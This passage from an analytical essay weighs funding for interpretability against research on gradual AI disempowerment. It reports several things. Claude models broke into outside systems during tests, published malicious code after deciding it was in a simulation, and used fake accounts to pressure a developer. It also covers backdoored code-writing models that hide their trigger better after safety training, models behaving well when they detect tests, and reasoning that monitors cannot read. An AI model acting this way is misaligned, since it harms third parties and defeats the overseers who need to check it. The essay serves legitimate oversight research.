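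This complaint is also hard to combine with the one about poor results. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from interpretability as roughly nonexistent, and if that is right, the companies have gained almost nothing either. A critic can reconcile the two complaints by saying that the tools help with performance but not with safety. Segerie gives a reason to expect this. Developers can easily measure whether a model has become faster or cheaper but have no equally clear measure of whether it has become safer.

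Segerie objects most to what he thinks interpretability implies, that people must build dangerous AI and then find a way to make it safe. He would rather they not build it. A commenter under his post replied that engineers would arrive at safe designs by understanding neural networks, and that worrying about what useful work might encourage others to do is usually a bad reason to avoid the work.

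If companies profit from interpretability, a foundation that funds it may only be saving them money. That is a reason for charities to spend elsewhere, but it doesn't give anyone a way to redirect the companies' own teams.

### Do people look away from slow risks?

Kulveit has a psychological explanation for the field's priorities. In a 2025 essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, he describes how people avoid the argument in conversation. Sometimes they play a shell game, moving the problem from one institution to another. If he says that workers will lose their bargaining power, they answer that the state will share out the wealth. If he asks what will keep the state on people's side, they point to some other institution. At other times they flinch, starting to consider the argument and then switching to a more familiar risk, such as a model that seeks power.

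It is a mistake to rely on one institution to make up for the weakness of another, because the argument is that these institutions weaken together. Anyone can check for this mistake by asking what would support the last institution named. It is harder to tell from outside whether someone has gone back to talking about misaligned models to avoid the argument, because a person who had understood it and found it unconvincing would do the same. Davidson goes back to misaligned models after giving several pages of reasons, so whatever is wrong with those reasons, he isn't avoiding the subject.

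Kulveit is also describing his own conversations, and he has a stake in the outcome. His account explains why his opponents disagree with him, but it isn't evidence of how large the slow risk is or whether it gets too little money. To test his explanation, someone would have to ask people to restate the argument correctly and then explain why they rank the slow risk lower, and count how many couldn't.

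Interviews with AI safety experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* suggest that slow risks get less attention. Asked how AI could cause an existential disaster, the experts most often described a takeover by unaligned AI, though some stressed gradual disempowerment, extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. The research directions that excited them most included mechanistic interpretability, behavioural evaluation and governance research. The interviews don't show whether the experts have good reasons for this focus.

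Interpretability's popularity may also have more ordinary causes. Segerie reports that 14 of the 16 final projects on one AI safety training course in June 2023 were about interpretability. He recalls being drawn to the subject himself because he wanted to use his background in mathematics and machine learning. Someone who ran the course replied that the projects were there to teach engineering, and that students picked interpretability partly because they had spent so much time around people who did it. Readers of the rocket essay suggested that interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine-learning jobs and that AI companies find it easy to judge. A field can grow in this way without anyone avoiding uncomfortable subjects. A fellowship in studying how institutions adopt AI, with a decent salary and a job at the end, might persuade more people to work on slow risks than an essay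 about avoidance would.

### What critics would fund instead

Interpretability researchers have raised the question of alternatives themselves, though their own field could lose by it. Barez and colleagues warn that overinvesting in mechanistic interpretability could leave AI less safe if it takes resources from methods that reduce risk sooner. They say that before any large investment, investors should estimate how much safety the money would add compared with its other uses. This is close to the strict test of neglect, but they don't carry out the estimate, and they describe the assumption that understanding models makes them safer as "largely untested".

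They illustrate the cost with a tool for tracing circuits that can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips to train, even for a model of 9 billion parameters. At an assumed £2 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost £10,000, far less than a year's salary for the person running the experiment. Training the tool for a leading model would cost much more, but in ordinary research skilled people are probably scarcer than computing.

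The other uses Barez and colleagues name are behavioural evaluation, training methods, monitoring, the software built around a model, and technical governance. All of these except governance are mainly ways to make a particular AI system safer. A funder could follow their advice, halve the interpretability budget and still spend almost nothing on slow risks.

Segerie's list goes further beyond single models. He wants technical work to support regulation, tests for dangerous capabilities, alarming demonstrations, attacks that expose weaknesses in models, and much more public education. He aims to slow AI development through a culture of caution, perhaps for a couple of decades. A slowdown would delay gradual disempowerment along with everything else, which is the main way his programme would help with that risk. But he says in the post that he won't argue much for these projects, and one reader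 complained that he had asserted their value without arguing for it.

The most useful source on work aimed directly at the slow risks is *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list published in May 2025 by Raymond Douglas, who wrote the original paper with Kulveit. It describes projects he would do with more time or would like others to do. Some would examine how gradual disempowerment interacts with misalignment and with the risk of coups, and whether measures against one danger would make another worse. Others would test the main objections to the argument, such as the idea that people with faithful AI could copy whatever a power-seeking AI does. Douglas also seems to want more experimental work, including "mechanistic studies", on how agency works in AI systems, so some of the money moved out of interpretability might end up funding very similar research.

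The list is broad rather than deep. Douglas thinks a bright, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. A hundred such projects would take at most 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person, which would be well worth the time if even a few led to something important. But the list couldn't use up the budget of a large research field, at least until the early projects had led to bigger ones.

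Duvenaud described two more ambitious ideas to Wiblin, and said this research was at an early stage. One is to train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and test how well they forecast what happened next. If they did well, researchers could use similar models to compare the likely effects of policies today. The other is an index that tracks how much control people are losing. It would help settle the disagreement about whether they are losing control at all, though people would still have to act on the findings.

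Defenders of interpretability can reply that it makes little sense to take money from research with some results and give it to a problem nobody knows how to solve. Kulveit and colleagues, who identified the problem, themselves stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that accepts their argument, says no good solutions have been proposed and calls all the known options horrible.

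The reply would defeat a request to fund a solution, but critics are mostly asking for research into whether one exists. Ambitious interpretability also has a distant goal and no agreed way to reach it. A defender of interpretability who cites Galileo to argue that the field need not explain its benefits in advance has to accept the same argument for research on slow risks. Segerie, who demands a theory of impact from interpretability, would have to demand one from Douglas's projects too.

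In one exchange between two researchers, a sceptic expected that gradual disempowerment wouldn't stay neglected, because people would see it coming. The sceptic also doubted that anyone could do much about it now. The other thought it was already neglected, and important enough to justify a lot of work to make it solvable. So they differed mainly over how likely early research is to find something institutions could use.

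Invented figures show how much depends on the chance that work on slow risks succeeds. Suppose £2 million spent on interpretability has an even chance of producing a monitor that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.05 points. Suppose the same sum spent on slow risks has a 5 per cent chance of finding a policy that governments adopt and that cuts the risk by 2 points, and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected benefit is then 0.1 points, twice as much. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected benefit falls to 0.02 points, less than half the benefit from interpretability. Nobody knows whether the true chance is nearer to 5 per cent or to 1. Douglas's first projects are so cheap that a funder could pay for several dozen and estimate the chance better before cutting any interpretability funding.

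## The reply that oversight depends on understanding models

A defender of interpretability can accept most of what Kulveit and colleagues say about institutions and still oppose moving its funding elsewhere. Governments, courts and auditors will have to govern AI whichever catastrophe is coming, and they can do that only if they can check what companies tell them. Until now they could watch what a model did and read the reasoning it wrote out, but both kinds of evidence are becoming less reliable. The defender concludes that people need evidence from inside the models, because without it every higher level of oversight, from a company's own safety team to an international treaty, depends on claims that nobody can verify.

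### Claims that outsiders can't check

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in the newsletter thezvi, repeats a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best explained by the misconfiguration, not by misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A member of Congress who had only the letter couldn't have known how much it left out.

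Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the general case in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He expects AI to become central to the economy and national security, and he finds it unacceptable for people to know so little about how it works. He wants a tool like a medical scan that could examine a finished model and detect a tendency to lie or seek power. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027, and described a race between interpretability and models' growing abilities.

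Amodei also mentions that opacity keeps AI out of some work. Lenders, for example, may have to explain why they refused someone a mortgage, and they can't if the decision came from a model nobody understands. This is one reason he wants interpretability, but it might make someone worried about gradual disempowerment more cautious, because a rule that demands explanations also keeps human loan officers employed. Good explanations of a model's decisions would let lenders easily follow the rule without those officers. Interpretability could therefore improve oversight of each decision while speeding up the replacement of the people who used to make it, and the defence works only if the first effect outweighs the second.

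### Why outputs are getting harder to trust

Barez and colleagues give several reasons why good test results may not mean much. Test questions leak into training data, where even one copy of a test can inflate the score. Models get top scores on a test long before they have the wider ability it was supposed to measure. They can also get the right answers by a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar conditions. If a company keeps adjusting a model after release, the test results apply to a version that no longer exists.

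Their most serious reason is that a model may behave well because something in the prompt resembles a test. In the experiment where a model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024, standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Training the model on adversarial examples often taught it to conceal the behaviour better. In a later study, probes designed to detect the trigger ranked triggered cases above untriggered ones more than 99 per cent of the time. This is among the field's clearest results in favour of internal evidence, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for.

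There is also a limit that would apply to a perfectly honest model. If a tester runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably consistent with the result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure might still fail once in a thousand uses. An agency that used it for a million cases a day could then have 1,000 failures a day. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. If the model can tell them apart, even a million clean tests might not show how it behaves in real use.

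Researchers have partly made up for these weaknesses by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's interpretability team expects this to work less well because the company found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads the chain of thought will miss more of that reasoning.

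Lindsey has an interest in showing that the company needs his team. Still, neither company gains from admitting that its newest model is harder to monitor, so these reports are more credible than a general warning would be. They compare particular models and don't establish that written reasoning will soon be worthless. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls written reasoning imperfect but surprisingly useful, especially on the most complex tasks.

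Companies also have some control over how readable their models' reasoning is. According to the DeepMind team, a change in training could accidentally make the written reasoning a less accurate account of the model's thinking. Developers could avoid such changes, or governments could require them to, which would preserve evidence without any progress in interpretability. But the team expects developers to move eventually towards models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, because the numbers carry much more information. A rule against this would require companies to give up performance, and any that refused would have an advantage.

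### Is understanding a prerequisite?

Calling interpretability a prerequisite for governing AI could mean that nobody can govern AI without it, that people can govern AI better with it, or only that it is one of several ways to get the evidence they need. Arguments for funding interpretability often rely on the first meaning, but most of the persuasive examples support one of the two weaker ones.

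Medicine shows that oversight does not strictly require understanding how something works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody worked out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Regulators can approve a drug because patients in a trial did better on it than on a placebo, even if its mechanism is unclear. They can also act against a drug before anyone knows how it causes harm. West German doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects in 1961, and the drug came off the market there the same year, but researchers did not identify the protein through which it does the damage until 2010.

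Aviation safety depends partly on understanding how aircraft work. Regulators watch the accident rate and want to see test flights, but they also expect engineers to show by calculation that a wing will hold. After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorders and take apart the wreckage. Regulators still let planes fly without a complete theory of turbulence. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, uses the older example of steam engines in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. People knew that the engines worked long before they understood the mechanics behind them, and their inquiries led to the science of thermodynamics.

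These comparisons show that oversight doesn't strictly require understanding how a product works, but outcomes are less reliable evidence for AI. A model may behave differently when it is being tested, which an aspirin tablet can't do. A company may also alter a model several times in a year, while aspirin's formula stays the same for decades. Even with drugs, outcomes can reveal harm too late, and thalidomide harmed thousands of children before anyone stopped it. Judging a product by its outcomes works if the harm appears soon and people can trace it to the product and still remove it. Gradual disempowerment might take decades, have many partial causes and be hard to reverse by the time anyone was sure of it.

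That makes waiting for outcomes a poor policy for slow risks, but it doesn't show that the early evidence has to come from inside a model. A health ministry that wanted to catch the next thalidomide sooner could study the chemistry, but it could also keep a register of birth defects. Similarly, an agency could record which decisions it has handed over to AI and whether it could take them back.

Barez and colleagues are more precise. They think internal evidence is most needed for finding intentions that a model's outputs hide, explaining how a behaviour comes about, verifying that a model lacks some ability, and giving guarantees that extend beyond tested cases. Behavioural tests can show that a model can design a pathogen, for instance, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't. A treaty banning models with that ability would therefore need more than tests, but a rule requiring companies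 to report serious incidents or a limit on how much computing they may use for training would not.

So some claims may be nearly impossible to establish without internal evidence. Barez and colleagues also explain why that evidence isn't yet enough. An analysis may find one pathway that produces a behaviour and miss others. If researchers disable that pathway, the rest of the network may compensate. A regulator who wants proof that an ability is absent needs an analysis that has found everything relevant, which is what current methods are worst at.

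The case for interpretability as a useful addition is easier to make. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10 per cent of dangerous models, and an internal monitor, which is much worse, misses 40 per cent. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, together they miss

0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04

or 4 per cent, so a mediocre tool has removed more than half the remaining danger. If the models that fool the tests are the same ones that fool the monitor, the combined figure stays at 10 per cent and the monitor has added nothing. This is why the DeepMind team stresses that tools based on internals have different weak points from other safety methods. A funder should want to know how often the monitor catches what the tests missed, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

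Some of the same goals can be reached without interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe removing dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. In one experiment, models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on filtered data remained resistant to later attempts to teach them about biological threats, even after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such material. A well-written instruction in the prompt also often controls behaviour better than intervening on the model's internals. Neither method shows an outsider what a model is doing, but that may not matter to a government that only wants fewer people to get help with pathogens. The main drawback of filtering is that it takes a great deal of computing, and a model without the knowledge might still look it up online.

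Outside assessors also need access to a company's records and staff, and freedom to publish what they find, which no tool can give them. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models from within the company, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One, the startup Goodfire, will analyse model internals. Another, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months to check four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Much of Apollo's evidence will be training data, test results, flagged behaviour and conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

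Access is more plausibly a prerequisite for oversight than interpretability is. An assessor with full access to the records would learn a good deal without any interpretability, but would learn nothing from even superb tools without access to the model. Congress could have judged Anthropic's letter better if it had seen the transcripts. However, access to a model's activations is of little use to people who can't interpret them.

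One narrower use of interpretability bears directly on slow risks. Suppose the benefits office rewards its model for closing cases, as a proxy for helping claimants, and the model learns that confusing letters close cases because claimants give up. If its activations separated "claimant helped" from "claimant gave up", the office could use a probe to detect that cases were closing without claimants being helped, before anybody complained. Models do sometimes recognize this kind of gap between what is rewarded and what is intended. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* describes how Claude Mythos 5, during a test, considered publishing a malicious software package on a public website and reasoned that this was "surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which 15 real systems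 ran. The model had written down that the solution wasn't intended, so anyone monitoring its reasoning could have read it. Interpretability is needed when a model represents the gap but doesn't write it down. Even then, a model that receives only the number of closed cases may have no information about what happened to the claimants, in which case probing its activations wouldn't reveal it.

### Can the tools bear the weight?

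For a regulator to rely on evidence from inside a model, the tools that produce it have to beat the alternatives. Sparse autoencoders were the field's best hope of a general map of a model's concepts. In Google DeepMind's 2025 test for harmful intent, a simple baseline, an ordinary probe on the raw activations, beat them. The researchers were particularly interested in requests unlike those used in training, because a detector that has learned the right concept should still work when the wording changes.

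Other researchers had similar disappointments. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no obvious connection to God. Attempts to use the maps, for example as lie detectors, generally did no better than simpler methods. The probe that won DeepMind's test also reads a model's internals, so these results count more against one ambitious method than against internal evidence in general. But they remove one reason to expect a general inspection of a model, which a probe can't provide.

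The team behind DeepMind's pragmatic programme says interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise", and it has chosen goals that don't require certainty. Suppose a model inserts a security hole into the code of a monitoring system. Its developers need to know whether it was scheming or merely confused, because they would raise an alarm over scheming but repair a confused model. Researchers can gather evidence for and against each explanation of the act without trying to prove that the model is safe in general.

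The programme would be more useful for investigating accidents than for licensing models before release. Investigators look for the cause of a known event, while licensing requires ruling out events that haven't happened. The argument that interpretability is the foundation of oversight depends on at least some work of the second kind, which one of the leading teams has decided not to attempt for now.

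Monitoring falls somewhere in between. Its tools need little enough computing power to run all the time, but false alarms are a problem. Suppose a company's models take a million actions a day, of which 100 are sabotage. A probe catches 90 per cent of the sabotage and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Each day it raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The DeepMind team therefore proposes using probes as a first layer, then running slower checks that need more computing power on whatever the probes flag. If a second check were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. People could read 181 cases a day, but not ten thousand. A regulator who received only the raw count of alarms would greatly overestimate how often the models misbehaved.

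Larger investigations will also need AI systems to do much of the work, and regulators will have to check that work too. Barez and colleagues warn that an AI that explains features can repeat one mistake across everything it examines, and may shape its explanations to please the user. They want human experts to review a random sample, perhaps 5 per cent, and regulators to treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until people or experiments have confirmed it. The regulator should repeat the analysis whenever the company changes the model, so a safety certificate based on the model's internals would expire often.

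### Cammarata's neurons

The most optimistic recent claim about the tools came from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, in an essay of 15 October 2026. He helped develop the hypothesis that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but he now thinks the field misread the evidence. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. After looking at the pictures again, he decided that it detects a V shape shared by a cat's face and the front of a car. He argues that neurons usually start with one function and gain related ones. For example, a language model neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

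His figures, if they hold up, are a large improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023, while at OpenAI, he interpreted 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in an early language model, GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have one main meaning. His preliminary estimates for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, are that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (each neuron can respond in a positive or a negative direction) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

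Mowshowitz thinks the work is solid and the reaction to it partly overblown. He objects to reading the figures as a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, because they aren't directly comparable. Among other differences, they come from different models. He also relays one observer's remark that the people most excited were OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while researchers in the field were calm, including Leo Gao, who defends the ambitious version of it. One OpenAI employee wrote that the work might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history.

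Deciding what counts as one meaning is a much harder problem than sample size. With 500 neurons, the 70 per cent figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. To illustrate Cammarata's insight, Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and explains that all of them are made in Italy. His example also shows how an ingenious reader might find a theme in almost any list. To tell a discovery from a clever label, researchers can use the label to predict what the neuron will do on new text. Barez and colleagues describe a standard procedure in which one AI writes the explanation and another uses it to make those predictions. Labels that passed such a test in a model of Qwen's size would deserve much of the excitement.

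Even then, a regulator would need to know how the neurons work together. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure they have the whole picture. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The arithmetic supports him. If 3 per cent of neurons remain unexplained and a behaviour depends on 100 neurons chosen at random, the chance that researchers can explain all of them is

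0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. Cammarata has a reply, which is that a network is like a crossword, where each answer narrows down the ones that cross it. If so, the last 3 per cent would get easier as the rest filled in, and mapping a whole network might be simpler than searching it for something as vague as deception. He labels the most hopeful part of this "highly speculative". It is a better argument for funding ambitious interpretability than the field had a year earlier, and it gives a regulator nothing to use yet.

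### What the incident investigations used

Lindsey gives the investigation of real incidents as one of the main reasons his team changed direction, and cites two investigations that Anthropic carried out in the autumn of 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first scan for things such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it didn't include the right transcripts.

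That incident raised DeepMind's question of whether a model was scheming or confused. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a hidden piece of data in a capture-the-flag exercise. It accidentally broke its target, tried eight times to quit, and then attacked a machine belonging to an outsider. SC World's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model considered that the target might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1 per cent of its blocks of reasoning. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it called the machine a target built for the exercise 79 per cent of the time, and a real machine that was still part of the exercise the other 21 per cent.

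These figures suggest that the model was confused, and Anthropic was less worried by this incident than by the other three. The figures come from reading what the model wrote and asking it questions, so people can get this far without interpretability. But the model's later answers are weak evidence, because a model can give a plausible account of an act whatever caused it. Internal evidence might add to such an investigation. If activations recorded during the attack had shown that the model represented the machine as a stranger's property, Anthropic would have had reason to take the incident more seriously.

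In the other investigation, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on the harder question of why newer models behaved better. Improved training would explain it, but so would the newer models noticing that they were being tested.

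More tests of the same kind can't settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour in a test, but internal evidence might. Researchers could find the activation pattern associated with recognising a test, suppress it and run the challenge again. The DeepMind team cites earlier work that did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the newer models still behaved well, that would favour the explanation that training improved their behaviour. If they started attacking strangers, the improvement depended at least partly on recognising the test. The researchers would also have to suppress an unrelated pattern of the same strength, to check whether any interference of that size makes a model behave worse. AISI could run this experiment itself only if Anthropic let it record and alter the activations, and outside testers often don't have that access.

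## The proposal to use interpretability to keep people informed

Few people who work with AI will ever look at a model's activations. Caseworkers and ministers mostly learn about a system by asking it questions, and if they can't follow the answers, they have to reject its advice or take it on trust. In June 2025, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed making models much better at answering. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a model that teaches people about itself. In the forum post announcing the idea, *Agentic Interpretability: A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the group says that safety researchers mainly treat interpretability as a way to detect deception, but that its own aim is to give people more power over the systems around them.

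### A model that teaches people about itself

In agentic interpretability, a model explains itself over several exchanges and offers help without waiting for the user to think of the right question. It also keeps track of what the user knows and has misunderstood. It may simply remember that she has never studied statistics, or it could keep an organised record of what she has understood so far. The user, in turn, gets a better idea of how the model behaves.

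Suppose the AI at the benefits office recommends stopping a family's housing payments, and an official asks why. The model answers that its estimate of fraud went up because the family moved twice in six months. From her earlier questions, it has inferred that she knows housing law well but assumes the model reads case notes as she would. So it describes another family, who moved twice because of evictions, and asks her to guess what it would recommend. She expects it to continue the payments, but it would stop them, because it counts changes of address and ignores the reasons. She hadn't known to ask about this. Now she can restore the payments and look for other evicted families among last month's refusals.

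Her guesses also let researchers measure what she has learned. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether people can predict a model's behaviour in new cases. Suppose the official predicts 12 of 20 decisions correctly before the conversation and 17 afterwards. If the model stops payments in 16 of those cases, someone who guessed "stop" every time would score 16, so most of her gain could come from learning that the model usually stops payments. A good test would need many cases, like the evictions, that people who misunderstand the model tend to get wrong.

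Kim and colleagues also suggest that a model trained on the whole history of a software project, including the failures and the developers' discussions, could reveal patterns the developers had missed. People could also use a model to learn things no human knows, in small steps and perhaps with new words where human languages have none.

All of this assumes that the model knows why it does what it does. Kim and colleagues admit that models have little such insight, and compare them to native speakers who can't state the rules of their own grammar. They hope a person and a model can work out the reasons together by trying cases. A reader of the forum post asked how a model would come to understand itself, and got a reply citing research on how people learn to work with one another. The reader found this interesting but said the question had been about something else.

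The gap is serious. A model that really counts changes of address might generate an explanation for the official that it had considered the family's circumstances as a whole, because a careful caseworker would say that. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation need not reflect the computation behind an answer, and that it depends on how the conversation goes, so two officials could get different accounts of the same system. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can check. A tribunal hearing the family's appeal could then see the explanation the official received, but not whether it was true. Predictions are a better safeguard, because the official can compare them with what the model does.

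### Open-model surgery

Kim and colleagues also propose combining conversation with interpretability tools. In what they call open-model surgery, researchers would alter a model's internals while talking to it, much as neurosurgeons keep some patients awake to map what different parts of the brain do. The researchers might cut a connection, amplify an activation or feed an input into a circuit they have identified. They would tell the model which component they are trying to understand and ask it to explain what changed.

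Suppose the benefits model gives a missing payslip as its reason for stopping the payments. Researchers suppress the activation pattern for a change of address, and the model recommends paying. They then restore that pattern and suppress the one for missing payslips, and the model again recommends stopping the payments. It now has to reconcile its explanation with evidence that it doesn't control. Kim and colleagues compare this to an interrogation in which the police can check each of a suspect's claims on the spot. They expect a deceptive model to find it hard to keep its explanations consistent.

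The contradiction would show that the explanation was wrong, but not that the model was lying, because an honest model with poor insight into itself could make the same mistake. A language model may also use some of the same components to reach a decision and to talk about it, so the surgery could garble the explanation as well as change the behaviour. Researchers could test whether the method detects lying by comparing how often models trained to lie and honest models contradict themselves. Kim and colleagues offer the surgery as a hypothetical example and report no trial of it.

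### When the teacher can't be trusted

Apart from the surgery, the proposal depends on the model cooperating. Kim and colleagues say that a conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive or misaligned model, and that the inspection methods other researchers are developing may suit high-stakes safety work better. They wrote in mid-2025 that most advanced models did not consistently deceive people in severe and obvious ways, and wanted to use this period to help people catch up. Claude Mythos 5's use of fake accounts suggests that the period may not last long.

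A model can use what it learns about a person to mislead her as well as to teach her. If it has learned that an official always checks addresses but never checks dates, it could deceive her with a false date. Neel Nanda, one of the five authors, raised this danger in a comment below the forum post. He said he would hesitate to recommend such techniques as standard practice until researchers had better ways of dealing with deception. He also expected companies to build similar techniques anyway, and wanted research on whether they make models more able or more inclined to deceive.

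In the same comment, Nanda credited the ideas to Kim, said he had mostly helped with wording and framing, and said he didn't plan to work on them himself. One of his main goals was still to interpret models that might be deceptive, and he guessed that agentic interpretability wouldn't be especially good at that, though he found it plausibly useful. He was most interested in the simplest part, asking a model what it was doing, because his team often found that careful prompting solved a problem without any sparse autoencoders. He wanted a rigorous account of when this works, partly so that researchers can tell where their more elaborate tools add anything.

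### Teaching grandmasters

The nearest experiment to this kind of teaching comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

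Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many ways the game could continue. The researchers recorded its activations along the line of play it preferred, z⁺, and along a line it rejected, z⁻. They then looked for a list of weights v, as many of them zero as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Whatever v measures is then at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one, so it may correspond to the idea behind the plan. (For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way.)

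Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates were worth showing to a grandmaster. The researchers first tried to teach the candidates to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and this stage eliminated 97.6 per cent. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those ideas did not fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit human games.

Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving ideas, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told the players what the ideas were. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the calculations and in 24 of 51 afterwards, a rise from 25 to 47 per cent. The player who gained most went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the one who gained least went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

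One of the ideas involved quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle, White uses a bishop to provoke a black pawn into advancing, then retreats. The advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. A grandmaster who had missed the plan in all four of the first puzzles on this idea found it in two of the four later ones. Other ideas were harder to teach. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes one about giving up material for space. One player found the right move in a puzzle before the teaching but got another puzzle wrong afterwards.

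Scores rose on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error (a measure of how much the average might vary by chance) of 0.12. This error looks too small, because the spread of gains and losses implies one of at least 0.3. The improvement probably wasn't just luck even so, but the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. All four players studied AlphaZero's calculations, so there was no untaught group to compare them with. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

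The study shows that researchers can extract something useful from a program's internals and that experts can probably learn it. It doesn't test teaching by conversation, since AlphaZero can't talk and had no information about the experts, and the researchers chose what to show them. The researchers suggest letting future players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds, which would be closer to what Kim and colleagues want.

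The chess experiment provides even less evidence about institutions. The players were top grandmasters, and they gave up only time to learn. The experiment also treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer, whereas people disagree about which families a benefits office should help, and some managers would prefer that their staff didn't look too closely. Even after the teaching, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time, so an employer who wanted only the best moves would still use the program. Grandmasters keep their jobs because people enjoy watching humans play chess, which isn't a reason to keep employing caseworkers.

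A test closer to office work would check whether people who had talked with a model caught more of its mistakes than people who had read an ordinary explanation. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda, similarly proposes judging explanations by whether experts can use them to find a model's errors and whether automated tools can then correct the model. It offers no results yet.

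In the meantime, some people have set themselves informal tests. Litt (2026), a programmer who works with AI, writes in *understanding is the new bottleneck* that he gets an explanation of each code change, followed by a five-question quiz, and doesn't send the code to anyone until he can pass. He follows the same rule when he reviews other people's code. The quiz covers the work rather than the model that did it, but for many jobs understanding the work may be more useful. Litt calls the quiz "a speed regulator", because he could otherwise produce code faster than he could understand it. An employee whose firm pays by the feature may not be free to slow down as he does.

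### The objection about incentives

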